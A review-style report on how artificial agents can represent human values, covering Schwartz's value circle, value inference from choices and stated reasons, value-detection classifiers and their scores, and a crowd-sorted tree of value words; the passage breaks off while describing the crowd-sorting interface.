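# Learning value taxonomies for multi-agent systems: from fixed value lists to context-specific hierarchies

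## Values, contexts and what artificial agents need to know about them

A value is an abstract ideal, such as fairness or safety, that guides what people choose and what they approve of. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, credits the first psychological theory of values to Philip Vernon and Gordon Allport in 1931. Computer scientists took up the subject much later, to build artificial agents. These programs choose actions on people's behalf or alongside them, so they need some account of what the people around them care about. The quickest way to supply one is to copy a list from psychology, most often Shalom Schwartz's. Other methods build the list from data, and some arrange it into a hierarchy for a particular setting.

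uHelp, an app from the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona, illustrates why the setting matters. People use it to find help among their acquaintances, such as someone to cover a shift or lend chairs for a party. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2023) recounts that uHelp's first community, a group of single mothers, understood fairness as balanced give and take, where nobody should keep asking for help without ever offering any. The developers then talked to a community that supports older people, who mostly ask for help and do not volunteer. The mothers' rule would have worked against them. In this community, fairness meant that the volunteers shared the work evenly, although both communities could have ticked "fairness" on a questionnaire.

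### Values, preferences, goals and norms

In *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, Morgan and Wyner found that many of the 57 papers they reviewed do not define "value", and that those that do mostly define values as "abstract principles that guide behaviour". According to Schwartz (2022), values are beliefs linked to feelings, hold across situations, and serve as standards for judging actions, policies and other people. He adds that each person ranks values by importance and, because almost any action bears on several values, is guided by the trade-off among them. A value system is a set of values together with the importance that a person, agent or group gives to each.

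A preference compares options. For example, a uHelp member may prefer lending chairs to covering a shift. The reasons for that choice come from the member's values, and the preference alone does not reveal them. Members with different values can also share a preference. Two members may both prefer to turn down requests from strangers, one out of concern for safety and the other for privacy. This is a persistent difficulty for any method that works from recorded choices. The literature also uses "value preferences" to mean the relative importance a person gives to different values, which is the ranking inside a value system and is separate from preferences between options.

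Goals are more concrete. Morgan and Wyner find that most authors treat a goal as a state of affairs that the agent wants to bring about, such as having twelve chairs in the garden by Saturday. Someone can reach that goal and be done with it. The psychologist Kurt Lewin, whom Steinert quotes, held that nobody "reaches" fairness in this way; fairness guides behaviour while people pursue particular aims. (Schwartz does call values "desirable goals", but he means goals broad enough to apply across situations.)

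A norm is a rule about what agents may, must or must not do. The intergovernmental biodiversity body IPBES defines norms as rules about accepted behaviour that support a society's underlying values. For example, a norm in uHelp could stop members from posting requests once they had asked for help far more often than they had given it. This would serve fairness as the single mothers understood it but damage fairness as the volunteers understood it.

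Norms matter in a multi-agent system because several agents, each choosing its own actions, share an environment and affect one another. The agents may be programs, people or a mixture. The uHelp app would become a mixed system if every member had a software assistant that accepted and declined requests. Values would then matter at two levels, which Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) call micro and macro in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*. At the micro level, each assistant should act on its own user's values, for instance by respecting her wish for privacy. At the macro level, the community needs norms that every assistant follows, and somebody has to derive them from the values of people who may disagree.

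### What changes with context

A context is the domain, the situation and the group of people for which someone wants to identify values. Liscio (2024) argues in *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence* that the importance people give to values shifts with their situation, where they are and who they are with. His standard example is a person who generally puts freedom above safety but reverses the order during a pandemic. He therefore recommends looking for context-specific values, which apply to one context and are defined within it.

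This conflicts with Schwartz's claim that values transcend situations, though part of the conflict is only apparent. Schwartz also writes that a value influences action when it is relevant in the context and important to the person, so a stable ranking can still produce different choices in different contexts. Osman and d'Inverno hold that the meaning of a value also varies with context, and they acknowledge that this view is closer to the design literature than to Schwartz. The uHelp account supports them, but it is weak evidence because it covers only a few communities and one of the researchers who wrote it helped develop the app.

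People within a single context can also disagree about values. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, distinguishes four disputes that stakeholders in a technology may have: whether a value is relevant at all, how much it matters compared with other values, which conception of it is best, and what it requires in a specific case. In a health app, for example, someone who thinks of privacy as secrecy will want the app to collect as little data as possible. Someone who thinks of it as control will want a screen where users can decide who sees what and change their choices later. Someone who thinks data should flow only where people find it appropriate, such as to the doctor but not to the employer, will want the designers to establish those expectations beforehand and build them into the app. If all three people rank privacy first, a method that records only labels and rankings will miss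 their disagreement.

Van de Poel raises the further difficulty that what people consider important may not be morally valuable. Some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race or gender, but that does not make discrimination valuable. He would subject stakeholders' stated values to critical scrutiny, for example in collective moral deliberation. Methods that learn values from opinions or choices record what people consider important, so deciding whether an agent should act on those values requires a separate judgement.

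### Three structures that share a name

"Value hierarchy" has at least three meanings in this literature, and authors rarely warn the reader which one they intend.

One way to organise values is in a tree, such as the taxonomy Osman describes, in which abstract concepts branch into concrete ones. For uHelp, fairness is at the top and branches into balanced give and take and balanced division of labour. A value lower in the tree is more specific, but its position doesn't show how much anyone cares about it.

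Psychologists more often use "hierarchy" to mean a ranking of values by importance. Milton Rokeach, whose work shaped Schwartz's, thought that all people share the same 36 values and that how a person ranks them is a crucial part of who that person is. According to Steinert, Rokeach assumed that every value ranks above or below every other, whereas Schwartz allows ties. Such a ranking belongs to a person or a group, and two members of the same community can rank the same values in opposite orders. This report treats the ranking as part of a value system.

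Designers use a third structure, the "values hierarchy", which van de Poel introduced in 2013. It has three levels: values, norms and design requirements. A team can build it downwards by specification, asking what a value requires in a given setting, or upwards by taking an existing requirement and asking why the designers want it. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?* applies the scheme to autonomy. It translates autonomy into a norm, to refrain from steering users' decisions, and translates that norm into a requirement to show users the options with their pros and cons. The guide stresses that these steps are not deductions, so two competent teams could start from the same value and arrive at different requirements.

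The levels of van de Poel's structure hold different kinds of things, namely values, norms and design requirements. In a tree of values, by contrast, each node is a more specific version of the one above it, although some trees end in conditions that a computer can check, which are close to design requirements. From here on, "value hierarchy" and "value taxonomy" mean a tree of values ordered from general to specific, unless otherwise stated.

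### From behaviour to the values of a group

Liscio and colleagues call the task of finding out what people value "value inference" and divide it into three steps. Identification finds the values relevant to the context and produces a value list. Estimation determines how each person prioritises the values on that list and produces one value system per person. Aggregation combines the individual value systems into a value system for the group. In his thesis the following year, Liscio inserted a classification step, which detects the values behind a piece of text, and treated aggregation as coming after inference.

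The first step is especially consequential because the estimation that follows can only distribute importance among values already on the list. If the list for a neighbourhood includes safety but not privacy, a member who declines every visit to her home for the sake of privacy will appear to care a great deal about safety. Aggregation then counts her in favour of safety, and the community may adopt identity checks, which she would strongly oppose. Neither later step can detect the error, since both take the list as given. A label that is too coarse does similar harm. If the single mothers and the volunteers both rate "fairness" highest but want incompatible rules, an aggregation method will wrongly find consensus.

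Liscio and colleagues illustrate the search for such faults with a hypothetical citizen, Amber, who takes part in an online deliberation on COVID-19 rules. Her estimated value system differs noticeably from that of society as a whole. Her software agent considers three explanations: the list of values may not cover what she cares about, the system may have misread her behaviour, or she may dispute that she differs from the rest at all. The agent would return to a different step for each explanation, which is a reason to keep the steps separate and inspectable. The paper appeared in a conference track for forward-looking ideas and contains no experiment. Liscio and colleagues describe the influence of identification on the other two steps as largely unexplored.

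Data about people's values traditionally come from questionnaires, but people asked about their values in general tend to give incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match what they do in real life. That is a reason to observe behaviour, and Liscio and colleagues start there, but they do not think behaviour is enough. Values often remain implicit in actions, and one action can serve several values. Inverse reinforcement learning, which uses a person's actions to infer the reward they seem to pursue, has a deeper problem because it cannot estimate a person's rationality and values at the same time. For example, a neighbour who never volunteers may care little about reciprocity, or he may care but keep forgetting.

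So they also use the reasons people give for their choices. A Dutch survey from the spring of 2020, which Liscio uses in his thesis, asked citizens which COVID-19 restrictions to lift first and invited them to explain their choices. One respondent who wanted nursing homes to admit visitors again wrote that "loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona". From the choice alone, an observer might have inferred that this person puts freedom above health. The explanation suggests that the person was concerned about health and saw loneliness as a threat to it.

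Reasons and choices can also contradict each other. Liscio's rule is then to give priority to the reasons, on the philosophical view that valuing something means giving it weight when deliberating. When he compared methods on a survey about energy policy, combining choices and reasons under this rule brought the estimates closer to those of human judges than using either source alone. This is encouraging, but the judges were only interpreting what respondents valued, and respondents may have constructed their stated reasons after choosing. Schwartz holds that people are rarely aware of their values in everyday decisions, except when an action brings cherished values into conflict.

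For this reason Liscio and colleagues want people involved throughout, both reflecting on their own values and deliberating with others. Amber's agent would ask her why she supported a particular proposal, which is easier to answer than a general question about her values. It would also show her which values it had inferred from her arguments, so that she could correct its mistakes. These conversations would take up her time, and any method that depends on them has to find enough people willing to have them.

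### Four requirements

A set of values should meet the four requirements below before many agents can act on it together. These requirements were made for comparing the methods in the following sections and are not a standard from the literature.

The labels must mean the same thing to everyone who uses them, including the people whose values they describe, the engineers, and agents built by different teams. Steinert points out that two people who both endorse loyalty may interpret it differently. A definition or a few examples beside each label will do more to prevent this than a better choice of word. Understandable labels also let people correct what a system has learned about their values. Osman and d'Inverno (2023), in *Human Values in Multi-Agent Systems*, expect ordinary users to approve or reject the broad picture a system has formed of their values, but not to check the weight of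 every node.

Each value also needs a grounding, which links its label to something a machine can compute. For a mutual-aid community, Osman and d'Inverno suggest a condition that a program can check against the record of exchanges: the number of times a member asks for help should be no more than 125% of the number of times the member has given it. Without such a link, an assistant may store the word "fairness" but be unable to tell a fair action from an unfair one. A grounding measures how far behaviour satisfies a value. It forbids nothing, so it is not yet a norm, but a community can build norms on it.

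The importance of a value must be able to vary by agent and by context. One set of weights for everyone would override the people who disagree with it. Even a separate set for each person would miss changes between contexts, such as when someone reorders freedom and safety in a pandemic. This requires storing importance separately from the list of values, so that members of a community can use the same list but prioritize its values differently.

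Finally, artificial agents need a way to revise values and to combine those of several parties. Van de Poel distinguishes five kinds of change: new values emerge, existing values become relevant to a technology for the first time, and the importance, best conception or specification of a value may shift. uHelp underwent such a change when its second community arrived. Combining values is harder than averaging numbers, because two agents may hold different lists, or the same list with different groundings. Revision and combination also interfere with each other. Once a community adds privacy to its list, for example, members' earlier rankings are incomplete, and someone has to estimate them again before the group's value system is meaningful.

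## Fixed value lists: Schwartz's system and its use in AI

In 1992, Shalom Schwartz set out to find basic values that people in every society would recognise. He started from three needs that no society can ignore: people must look after their bodies, coordinate with one another, and keep their groups alive. From these he derived ten values, such as security, benevolence and self-direction. A developer who adopts them for an artificial agent also gets definitions, translated questionnaires and three decades of data. In *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of measuring instruments, Schwartz's theory was the most common model of values, used in 34 articles compared with ten for moral foundations.

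### From survey items to a circle

Schwartz's original questionnaire has 56 items. Each names a value and explains it in a few words, and respondents rate how important it is as a guiding principle in their lives. According to *Whose Values?* (2025), the original theory rests on the answers of 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries. A later instrument, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, describes a person without naming any values and asks respondents how much that person is like them. One portrait for self-direction begins "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to him." *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders* used a short version of this questionnaire and subtracted each respondent's average answer from each of their scores. This removes individual habits in using the scale, such as agreeing with everything, and leaves the relative importance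 of each value to that person.

Schwartz also predicted that the ten values would form a circle, in which neighbours are compatible and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Defying authority, for example, serves both self-direction and stimulation but conflicts with conformity. Researchers test this arrangement with multidimensional scaling, which maps the survey items so that two items lie close together if people who rate one highly also tend to rate the other highly. If the theory is right, the items for each value form a cluster and the clusters follow the predicted order around the circle.

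Schwartz divides the circle into four higher-order groups, with openness to change opposite conservation and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence. He also divides it in half in two other ways, by whether values have a personal or a social focus and by whether they express growth or self-protection.

| Higher-order group | Ten original values | 19 refined values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Self-direction–thought, self-direction–action, stimulation, hedonism |
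| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Achievement, power–dominance, power–resources, face |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Security–personal, security–societal, conformity–rules, conformity–interpersonal, tradition, humility |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Benevolence–caring, benevolence–dependability, universalism–concern, universalism–nature, universalism–tolerance |

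A few values fall on the border between groups. Hedonism has elements of both openness and self-enhancement, face (protecting one's public image) lies between power and security, and humility lies between conservation and self-transcendence.

*Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) expanded the list from ten values to 19. It returned to an assumption that most users of the theory had ignored, that the circle of values is a continuum, like the colour wheel. Schwartz had called his own division of it "arbitrary" from the start. A finer division can matter a great deal. The original list counts concern for the stability of society and concern for personal safety as one value, "security", but in Italy, Spain and Germany, people who cared about the stability of society tended to expect bad consequences from immigration, while concern for personal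 safety did not predict that view. Before settling on the new values, the team looked for subgroups in 344 maps of earlier survey data from 83 countries and checked them against previous factor analyses, which test whether answers to items vary together as a theory predicts.

### What the surveys establish

Schwartz and colleagues then wrote a 57-item portrait questionnaire, with three items for each of the 19 values, and gave it to 6,059 people in ten countries. The answers distinguished all 19 values and largely matched the predicted order. The researchers recruited people who were easy to reach, in classrooms, online and in Turkish cafeterias, and almost two thirds of the respondents were university students. They considered this sample sufficient because they were testing the structure of values and did not compare how important the values were across countries.

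Larger studies followed. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, analysed answers from 53,472 people in 32 language versions. A revised questionnaire gave reliable scores for 15 values in nearly all of the 49 groups, and for two more in most groups. In China, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, consistently measured all 19 values and the four higher-order groups in a sample of 9,590 people. Any list made for a single application is likely to have much less evidence behind it.

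Drawing on findings from 82 countries, Schwartz's *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports that individuals differ substantially in their value priorities, but that the average priorities of most social groups follow a similar order. An assistant that started from its user's national average would therefore learn little about how that user's priorities differ from other people's.

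Adjacent values are harder to measure separately. Their meanings overlap, so some items express two values at once, and scores for adjacent values correlate strongly. Broad values are also measured less reliably, because Schwartz chose varied items to cover each value fully, and varied items agree less well with each other. Narrower values were meant to reduce this problem, with mixed success. In *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, reliability on a scale from 0 to 1 ranged from 0.59 for humility to 0.87 for universalism–nature.

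Comparing average scores between countries requires scalar invariance as well as a reliable scale. Scalar invariance means that people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answers wherever they live. Without it, a higher average in one country may reflect a difference in how people answer questionnaires. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that analysts using the 21-item version in the European Social Survey could separate only seven values, even after merging some neighbouring ones, and could not establish scalar invariance for those seven.

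The order of values around the circle also varies between samples. In about half of the samples that used the earlier portrait questionnaire, universalism and benevolence swapped places. The item on health, which Schwartz had counted as part of security, was far from security in 45% of the 255 samples that used the original questionnaire. Schwartz and colleagues conclude that its meaning may vary considerably across cultures. Developers who assume that a translated label keeps its meaning may therefore be mistaken.

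### Rokeach's list and Moral Foundations Theory

Schwartz's predecessor Rokeach divided his 36 values into 18 desirable end states, such as a world at peace, and 18 ways of behaving, such as honesty. People rank each set separately. Schwartz's main addition was an account of which values conflict, which Rokeach's list lacks.

Social and cultural psychologists developed Moral Foundations Theory to explain moral judgement. They compare its foundations to taste receptors, a few innate sensitivities that combine to produce the variety people experience. Each of the five foundations pairs a virtue with a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, purity and degradation. *VALUEFLOW* (2026), a paper on steering language models by values, notes that researchers often add liberty and oppression. The theory covers less ground than Schwartz's and lacks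 categories for achievement and stimulation, but its ten virtue and vice labels suit the study of moral language, and several large collections of annotated text use them.

### Values as weights in a decision rule

An agent can use a value list to choose between actions. In the simplest design, each value *v* has a weight *w*, which represents its importance to the user, and each action *a* has a score for how far it promotes or damages that value. The agent multiplies and adds:

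total(*a*) = Σ *w*(*v*) × score(*a*, *v*)

Suppose a newcomer to the mutual-aid app uHelp asks to store furniture in a member's flat on Saturday. The member's assistant considers three of Schwartz's values. Accepting promotes benevolence–caring (+1), slightly endangers security–personal (−0.5) because she does not know the newcomer, and limits self-direction–action (−0.5) because she has to stay at home. Declining scores zero on all three. If her weights for these values are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, in that order, accepting scores 0.5 − 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.25, and the assistant accepts. For a neighbour with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, accepting scores 0.2 − 0.3 − 0.1 = −0.2, and his assistant declines the same request.

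The rule is easy to inspect and keeps the list of values separate from their weights. A Schwartz questionnaire can supply starting weights but not the action scores, which in the example affect the result as much as the weights do. Someone has to decide that letting in a newcomer lowers personal security by half a point, and two developers could reasonably disagree about that.

### Values as labels for text

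Most AI research on fixed lists uses the listed values as labels that a program, called a classifier, assigns to text. An agent could run a classifier on its user's messages to find out which values she appeals to. In *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested how well classifiers detect the 19 refined values, and whether Schwartz's grouping of the values makes detection easier. They used 74,231 sentences from a public benchmark of news articles and political manifestos, in English or machine-translated into it. Annotators had marked which values each sentence expresses, and about half express none.

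The main score in this research is macro-F1. For each value, F1 combines precision (the share of sentences labeled with the value that express it) and recall (the share of sentences expressing the value that the classifier labels with it). Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores over all values, so a rare value like humility counts as much as a common one like societal security. A perfect classifier scores 1.

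The classifiers detected the broad groups moderately well, scoring 0.58 for growth against self-protection but only 0.42 for openness to change against conservation. Openness was harder to recognise than conservation, probably because only about 8% of sentences express it, compared with 20% for conservation.

Yeste and Rosso then used the groups as gates. A first classifier predicts whether a sentence expresses any value in a group, such as conservation. If not, the system blocks tradition, security and the other values in that group, even if the more detailed classifier detected them. This can remove false alarms, but it cannot recover a value that the detailed classifier missed. If that classifier finds 70% of the sentences about tradition and the gate opens for 80% of those, recall falls to 56%. The table gives Yeste and Rosso's best scores for the values in each group.

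| Group | Values in the group | Macro-F1 without gate | Macro-F1 with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 11 | 0.286 | 0.271 |
| Self-protection | 10 | 0.321 | 0.306 |
| Social focus | 10 | 0.330 | 0.326 |
| Personal focus | 9 | 0.305 | 0.287 |
| Openness to change | 4 | 0.240 | 0.235 |
| Conservation | 7 | 0.301 | 0.297 |
| Self-transcendence | 6 | 0.302 | 0.307 |
| Self-enhancement | 5 | 0.338 | 0.320 |

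The gate raised the score only for self-transcendence. Yeste and Rosso trained each model once, so they treat differences of one to two points as possible noise, and this gain was smaller than that. Adjusting the classifier's cut-off for assigning a label and combining the votes of several models helped more reliably. The result is evidence against using the groups as strict filters. Yeste and Rosso did not test whether a softer use would help, such as letting a likely group raise the probability of its values.

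A single sentence often gives a classifier too little context. In a later study, *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) varied how much of the surrounding document the classifier received. With the full document, the smaller of two classifiers trained for the task improved from 0.260 to 0.285 and the larger from 0.242 to 0.280. A window of two sentences on either side helped the smaller one but lowered the larger one's score to 0.207. Three general language models, given instructions but no training examples, mostly did worse with the full document. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, fell from 0.215 to 0.171.

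They also gave the models short passages from a hand-made collection of 58 definitions, guidelines and contrasts between similar values. This raised the average score in every condition, and the small trained classifier reached the study's best result, 0.314. When they replaced the relevant passages with random ones from the same collection, the classifier still scored 0.311, so any explanations of the values seem to have helped it. Gemma 3 12B, the language model in this test, needed passages relevant to the sentence. The language models date from 2024 and early 2025 and had no examples to learn from, so their scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

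For an agent, the uneven distribution of errors across values is more troubling than the average error. No system in the study scored above 0.18 for humility, self-direction–thought or conformity–interpersonal. An assistant that estimated its user's values by counting labels in her messages would tend to underrate these values, and more messages would not correct the bias. Humility also had the least reliable survey scale in the comparison above, so the concept itself may be hard to measure, but its low score may also reflect that it is among the rarest labels in the benchmark.

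Detecting a value also doesn't establish whose value it is or whether the text supports it. The benchmark distinguishes values that a sentence presents as attained from those it presents as constrained, but Yeste and Rosso merged the two. As a result, a sentence about people following a rule and one about people breaking it can both count as conformity–rules. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts*, built a dataset of 2,865 news articles using another predefined taxonomy, with 54 values in 20 categories. Each label is tied to an actor in a specific event and records whether the actor's conduct agrees with the value or contradicts it. An agent needs labels of this kind to tell its user's values from those of the people she is complaining about.

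### The same category in different domains

A classifier trained on one subject may fail on another because people express a value differently there. For example, people talking about safety mention speed limits and seat belts when the subject is driving, but masks and social distancing when it is a pandemic. *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values* (Liscio, Dondera and colleagues, 2022) gives this example and measures the effect on 35,108 tweets about seven topics, including Black Lives Matter, All Lives Matter, the 2016 US election and Hurricane Sandy. Annotators had labelled the tweets with the ten virtues and vices of Moral Foundations Theory, or as nonmoral.

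The team treated each topic as a domain and trained versions of BERT, a language model that was standard for such work at the time. Models trained on six topics and tested on the seventh reached an average macro-F1 of 0.451, not far below the 0.467 of models trained on the seventh topic alone. Training on the six and then continuing on the seventh gave 0.542. After training on the six, a model needed only a tenth of the seventh topic's tweets to match one trained on nine tenths of them alone. Models trained on a single topic scored only 0.307 on the other six. What a classifier learns about moral language therefore carries over in part, especially when the training material is varied.

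After the extra training to adapt the classifier, its average score on the six original topics fell from 0.661 to 0.549, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. If several communities shared one classifier and its developers kept adapting it to the newest community, it could get worse at classifying text from the others.

A year later, Liscio, Araque and colleagues (2023), in *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?*, examined which words the classifiers relied on. Their method, Tomea, estimates how much each word pushes a classifier towards a label by comparing the classifier's predictions with and without the word. This gives a weighted vocabulary for every label in every domain. Tomea then takes the *n* words that two domains share, puts their standardised weights for one label into two lists, one for each domain, and divides the Euclidean distance between the lists by *n*.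 It combines the distances for all ten labels into a single distance between the domains.

The further apart two domains were by this distance, the lower the score of a model trained on one and tested on the other (a correlation of −0.79). This relation did not hold for the Baltimore protests or for a set of tweets about hate speech, both of which contain few moral labels. Even two of the most similar domains, the All Lives Matter and Black Lives Matter tweets, differed in the words that had high weights for subversion. These included "overthrow" and "mayhem" in the All Lives Matter tweets, and "encourage" and "defiance" in the Black Lives Matter tweets. The researchers read this as condemnation of subversion in the first domain and approval in the second.

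Human judges agreed only partly with Tomea. When 159 crowd workers compared the vocabularies, the correlation between their judgements and Tomea's distances averaged 0.4, ranging from 0.74 for fairness to −0.05 for purity. Different wording also does not prove that people understand a value differently. Mentions of seat belts and masks may reflect the same idea of safety, and a classifier with broader knowledge could learn to connect them.

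Later work has tested whether classifiers transfer to text that differs more than one Twitter topic does from another. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) reports encouraging preliminary transfer between Twitter and Reddit. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) had enough success on new kinds of text, such as debate arguments and short moral scenarios, to recommend its model for use without retraining. *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (2025) reports much less favourable results: models trained on Twitter found only 4% of the Reddit posts that express care and 1 to 2% of those that express authority. Models trained on Reddit lost less performance when applied to Twitter. Whether a classifier transfers evidently depends on the model, the label and the direction of transfer,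 so a developer has to test it on text from the community that will use it.

Another problem is that the Reddit corpus's annotators used the labels equality and proportionality where the Twitter corpus has only fairness, which made that category hard to compare. uHelp's communities differ in a similar way, with the volunteers closer to equality and the single mothers closer to proportionality.

### The case for a fixed list and the case against

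The strongest reason to keep a fixed list is comparability. If two developers both describe their users by weights on Schwartz's 19 values, their assistants can compare those users directly, without first translating one list into another. Researchers, likewise, can only rank classifiers that predict the same labels. Schwartz's list also has a long record of testing. His surveys give reason to believe that people distinguish most of the 19 values, and a developer who writes a new list for an app has to gather such evidence for its values from scratch.

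The circle predicts which values will conflict, which a new list does not. An assistant that knows its user cares about tradition, but has no evidence about self-direction–thought, can start with a low estimate for self-direction–thought and correct it later. It should treat that estimate as tentative, because Schwartz and colleagues caution that distances around the circle may be unequal, so the values that face each other are not always those in sharpest conflict. The pattern also concerns general priorities, and a single action can serve opposing values. For example, organising the neighbourhood's yearly festival may appeal to both a member's sense of tradition and her taste for excitement.

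Critics object that much of a general list is irrelevant to any given task. Psychologists also trim the list. *When cultures clash*, a study of Dutch attitudes towards migrants, left out three of the 19 values because they did not fit. Noticing that a value is missing is harder than removing one, and a fixed list does not help with this. Privacy, for example, is not among the 19 labels, although it could decide whether a uHelp member lets anyone into her home. This concern led to Liscio's Axies method, which is used to identify values in people's opinions about one subject. An experiment has compared its lists with Schwartz's.

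A label can also be relevant but too broad to resolve a disagreement. In the refined theory, both of uHelp's ideas of fairness would fall under universalism–concern, defined as commitment to equality, justice and protection for all people. Both communities could endorse that definition and still disagree about the rule. Schwartz addressed this breadth by dividing the circle of values more finely, and the immigration example shows that this can work. But he based the divisions on differences in people's answers across many countries, so they would not capture a distinction that matters only in one mutual-aid app.

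When priorities shift with context, an agent can keep the same list of values and change their weights. Shifting priorities are therefore a reason not to fill in one questionnaire and use the result everywhere. Liscio's warning that a preloaded value system would likely reflect "only a small subset of (powerful) individuals" also applies mainly to fixed weights. The list itself is inadequate only when a new context brings in a value that it lacks or changes what an existing value means.

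These arguments concern different requirements among the four for values that many agents can act on. A fixed list does fairly well on shared meaning because its labels come with definitions and careful translations. The definitions give people a common starting point, but people can still understand the same value quite differently, as the health item and the two ideas of fairness show.

Schwartz's system offers very little help with grounding. Its questionnaires measure how much a person cares about a value, but an agent needs to know whether an action would promote that value. Text classifiers link value labels to data, but only to statements, and they make many errors. A classifier might recognise that a message appeals to benevolence but be unable to tell whether accepting the newcomer's furniture would be benevolent. Developers can add their own measures to a fixed list, as in the weighted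 rule, but the decades of testing behind Schwartz's system don't cover those measures, which determine what the agent does.

The list works best for representing how the importance of values varies. Schwartz designed his surveys to show how individuals differ in the importance they give to a common set of values, and software can store a separate set of weights for each person and context. Obtaining those weights takes more work, because people won't answer 57 questions again whenever the situation changes.

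A common list also lets a community combine its members' value systems by averaging their weights, without first matching labels. The average is only meaningful if members use the answer scale in the same way and mean the same thing by each value, and the European data and uHelp give reasons to doubt both. Such a list is slow to revise by design. Schwartz took twenty years to go from 10 values to 19. If a community added privacy to its own copy, the new value would have no survey items, no place on the circle and no counterpart in other agents' lists.

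## Sorting value words into a tree with crowd workers

A questionnaire built on Schwartz's list can only measure the values on that list. In *Values in Words* (2015), Boyd, Wilson and colleagues instead asked people to describe their values in their own words and drew the categories from the answers. Two of them, Steven Wilson and Rada Mihalcea, later used these and similar answers to build a tree of value words. Crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online, sorted the words.

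### Values in people's own words

In 2014, Boyd and colleagues recruited 767 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for crowd work. Participants wrote for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives and for another six about everything they had done in the past week. They also filled in Schwartz's questionnaire. The three tasks came in random order.

The team then looked for words that often appear in the same essays. *Natural Language Processing for Personal Values and Human Activities* (Wilson, 2019) describes the usual steps. The method drops words such as "the" and words found in fewer than 5% of the essays, then records which of the remaining words each essay contains. Principal components analysis finds groups of words that occur together, and the researchers name each group as a theme. The values essays produced 16 themes, including honesty, work and religion,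 and the essays about the past week produced 27, including chores, gaming and pet care. A person's score for a theme is the percentage of their words that belong to it, so a 100-word essay with four empathy words scores 4% for empathy.

The value themes predicted 14 of the 27 behaviour themes, while Schwartz's ten values predicted only six. One respondent, who wrote about working hard and earning money honestly, used work words more than four times as often as the average participant. The same person's achievement score on Schwartz's questionnaire was almost exactly their own average across all items.

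These links are weak, however. Boyd and colleagues counted a behaviour as predicted if a value explained at least 1% of the differences between people, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.1. The sixteen themes also had more chances to reach that threshold than the questionnaire's ten values. The two essays share vocabulary as well. "Child" belongs to both a value theme about family and a behaviour theme about family care, so a parent who uses the word in both essays helps create a link between the two themes. The team removed such shared words in a follow-up with 130,828 Facebook users, and the value themes again predicted more than the questionnaire did. But in that study the value words and the behaviours came from the same status updates, which gives the themes another advantage.

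Boyd later co-wrote a paper more sceptical of this approach, *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, with Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues. They find it unsurprising that categories drawn from a set of texts fit those texts better than categories from a theory, and argue that such categories hardly generalise because they mix people's values with peculiarities of the texts. Schwartz's list is also related to daily life. In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) asked 703 people about 209 everyday acts and identified acts characteristic of his refined values. The study by Boyd and colleagues is therefore better evidence that people name things the questionnaire leaves out than that free writing measures values more accurately.

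### A rough tree from word meanings

The sixteen themes are still a flat list. *Building and Validating Hierarchical Lexicons with a Case Study on Personal Values* (Wilson, Shen and Mihalcea, 2018) organizes value words into a tree, so that a researcher can measure a broad category, such as relationships, or a narrower one within it, such as family. The result is a lexicon, a collection of words grouped by category, which a program can use to count how often a text refers to each category.

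The team began by collecting words. In Kenya, the Philippines, and Trinidad and Tobago, 500 people per country texted the three values most important to them. Another 500 crowd workers in the United States and 500 in India did the same online. The team added words and two-word phrases that occurred at least ten times in American and Indian essays about values, and 50 terms from a list by the philanthropist John Templeton, whose foundation helped to fund the work. After they corrected spellings and deleted duplicates, 376 words and phrases remained, among them "peace", "patience", "money" and "belief in god".

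A computer made the first draft of the tree. It represented each word by an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that words with similar meanings lie close together, and each phrase by the average of its words' embeddings. The distance between two embeddings *u* and *v* was the cosine distance:

*d*(*u*, *v*) = 1 − (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The distance between two vectors is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Agglomerative clustering then joined the two closest items into a group and kept joining items and groups until a single tree contained them all. Each join combines two things, so the result is a binary tree with the 376 words and phrases at the tips of its branches.

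This draft saves the crowd from sorting everything from scratch, but embeddings capture meaning only loosely, and a binary tree cannot place three values directly under the same parent.

### How the crowd re-sorts it

The program works through the draft from the bottom up: at each branching point, it has workers sort the smaller branches first, then the branching point itself. If the workers create new groups there, the program sends those out for sorting too. It skips branches with only one or two words because they allow only one arrangement.

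The screen shows each branch as a column and each of its sub-branches as a box in that column. Each box lists up to ten words picked at random from its sub-branch. Workers can drag boxes between columns, start new columns, or leave the boxes where they are. They then type a name for each column.

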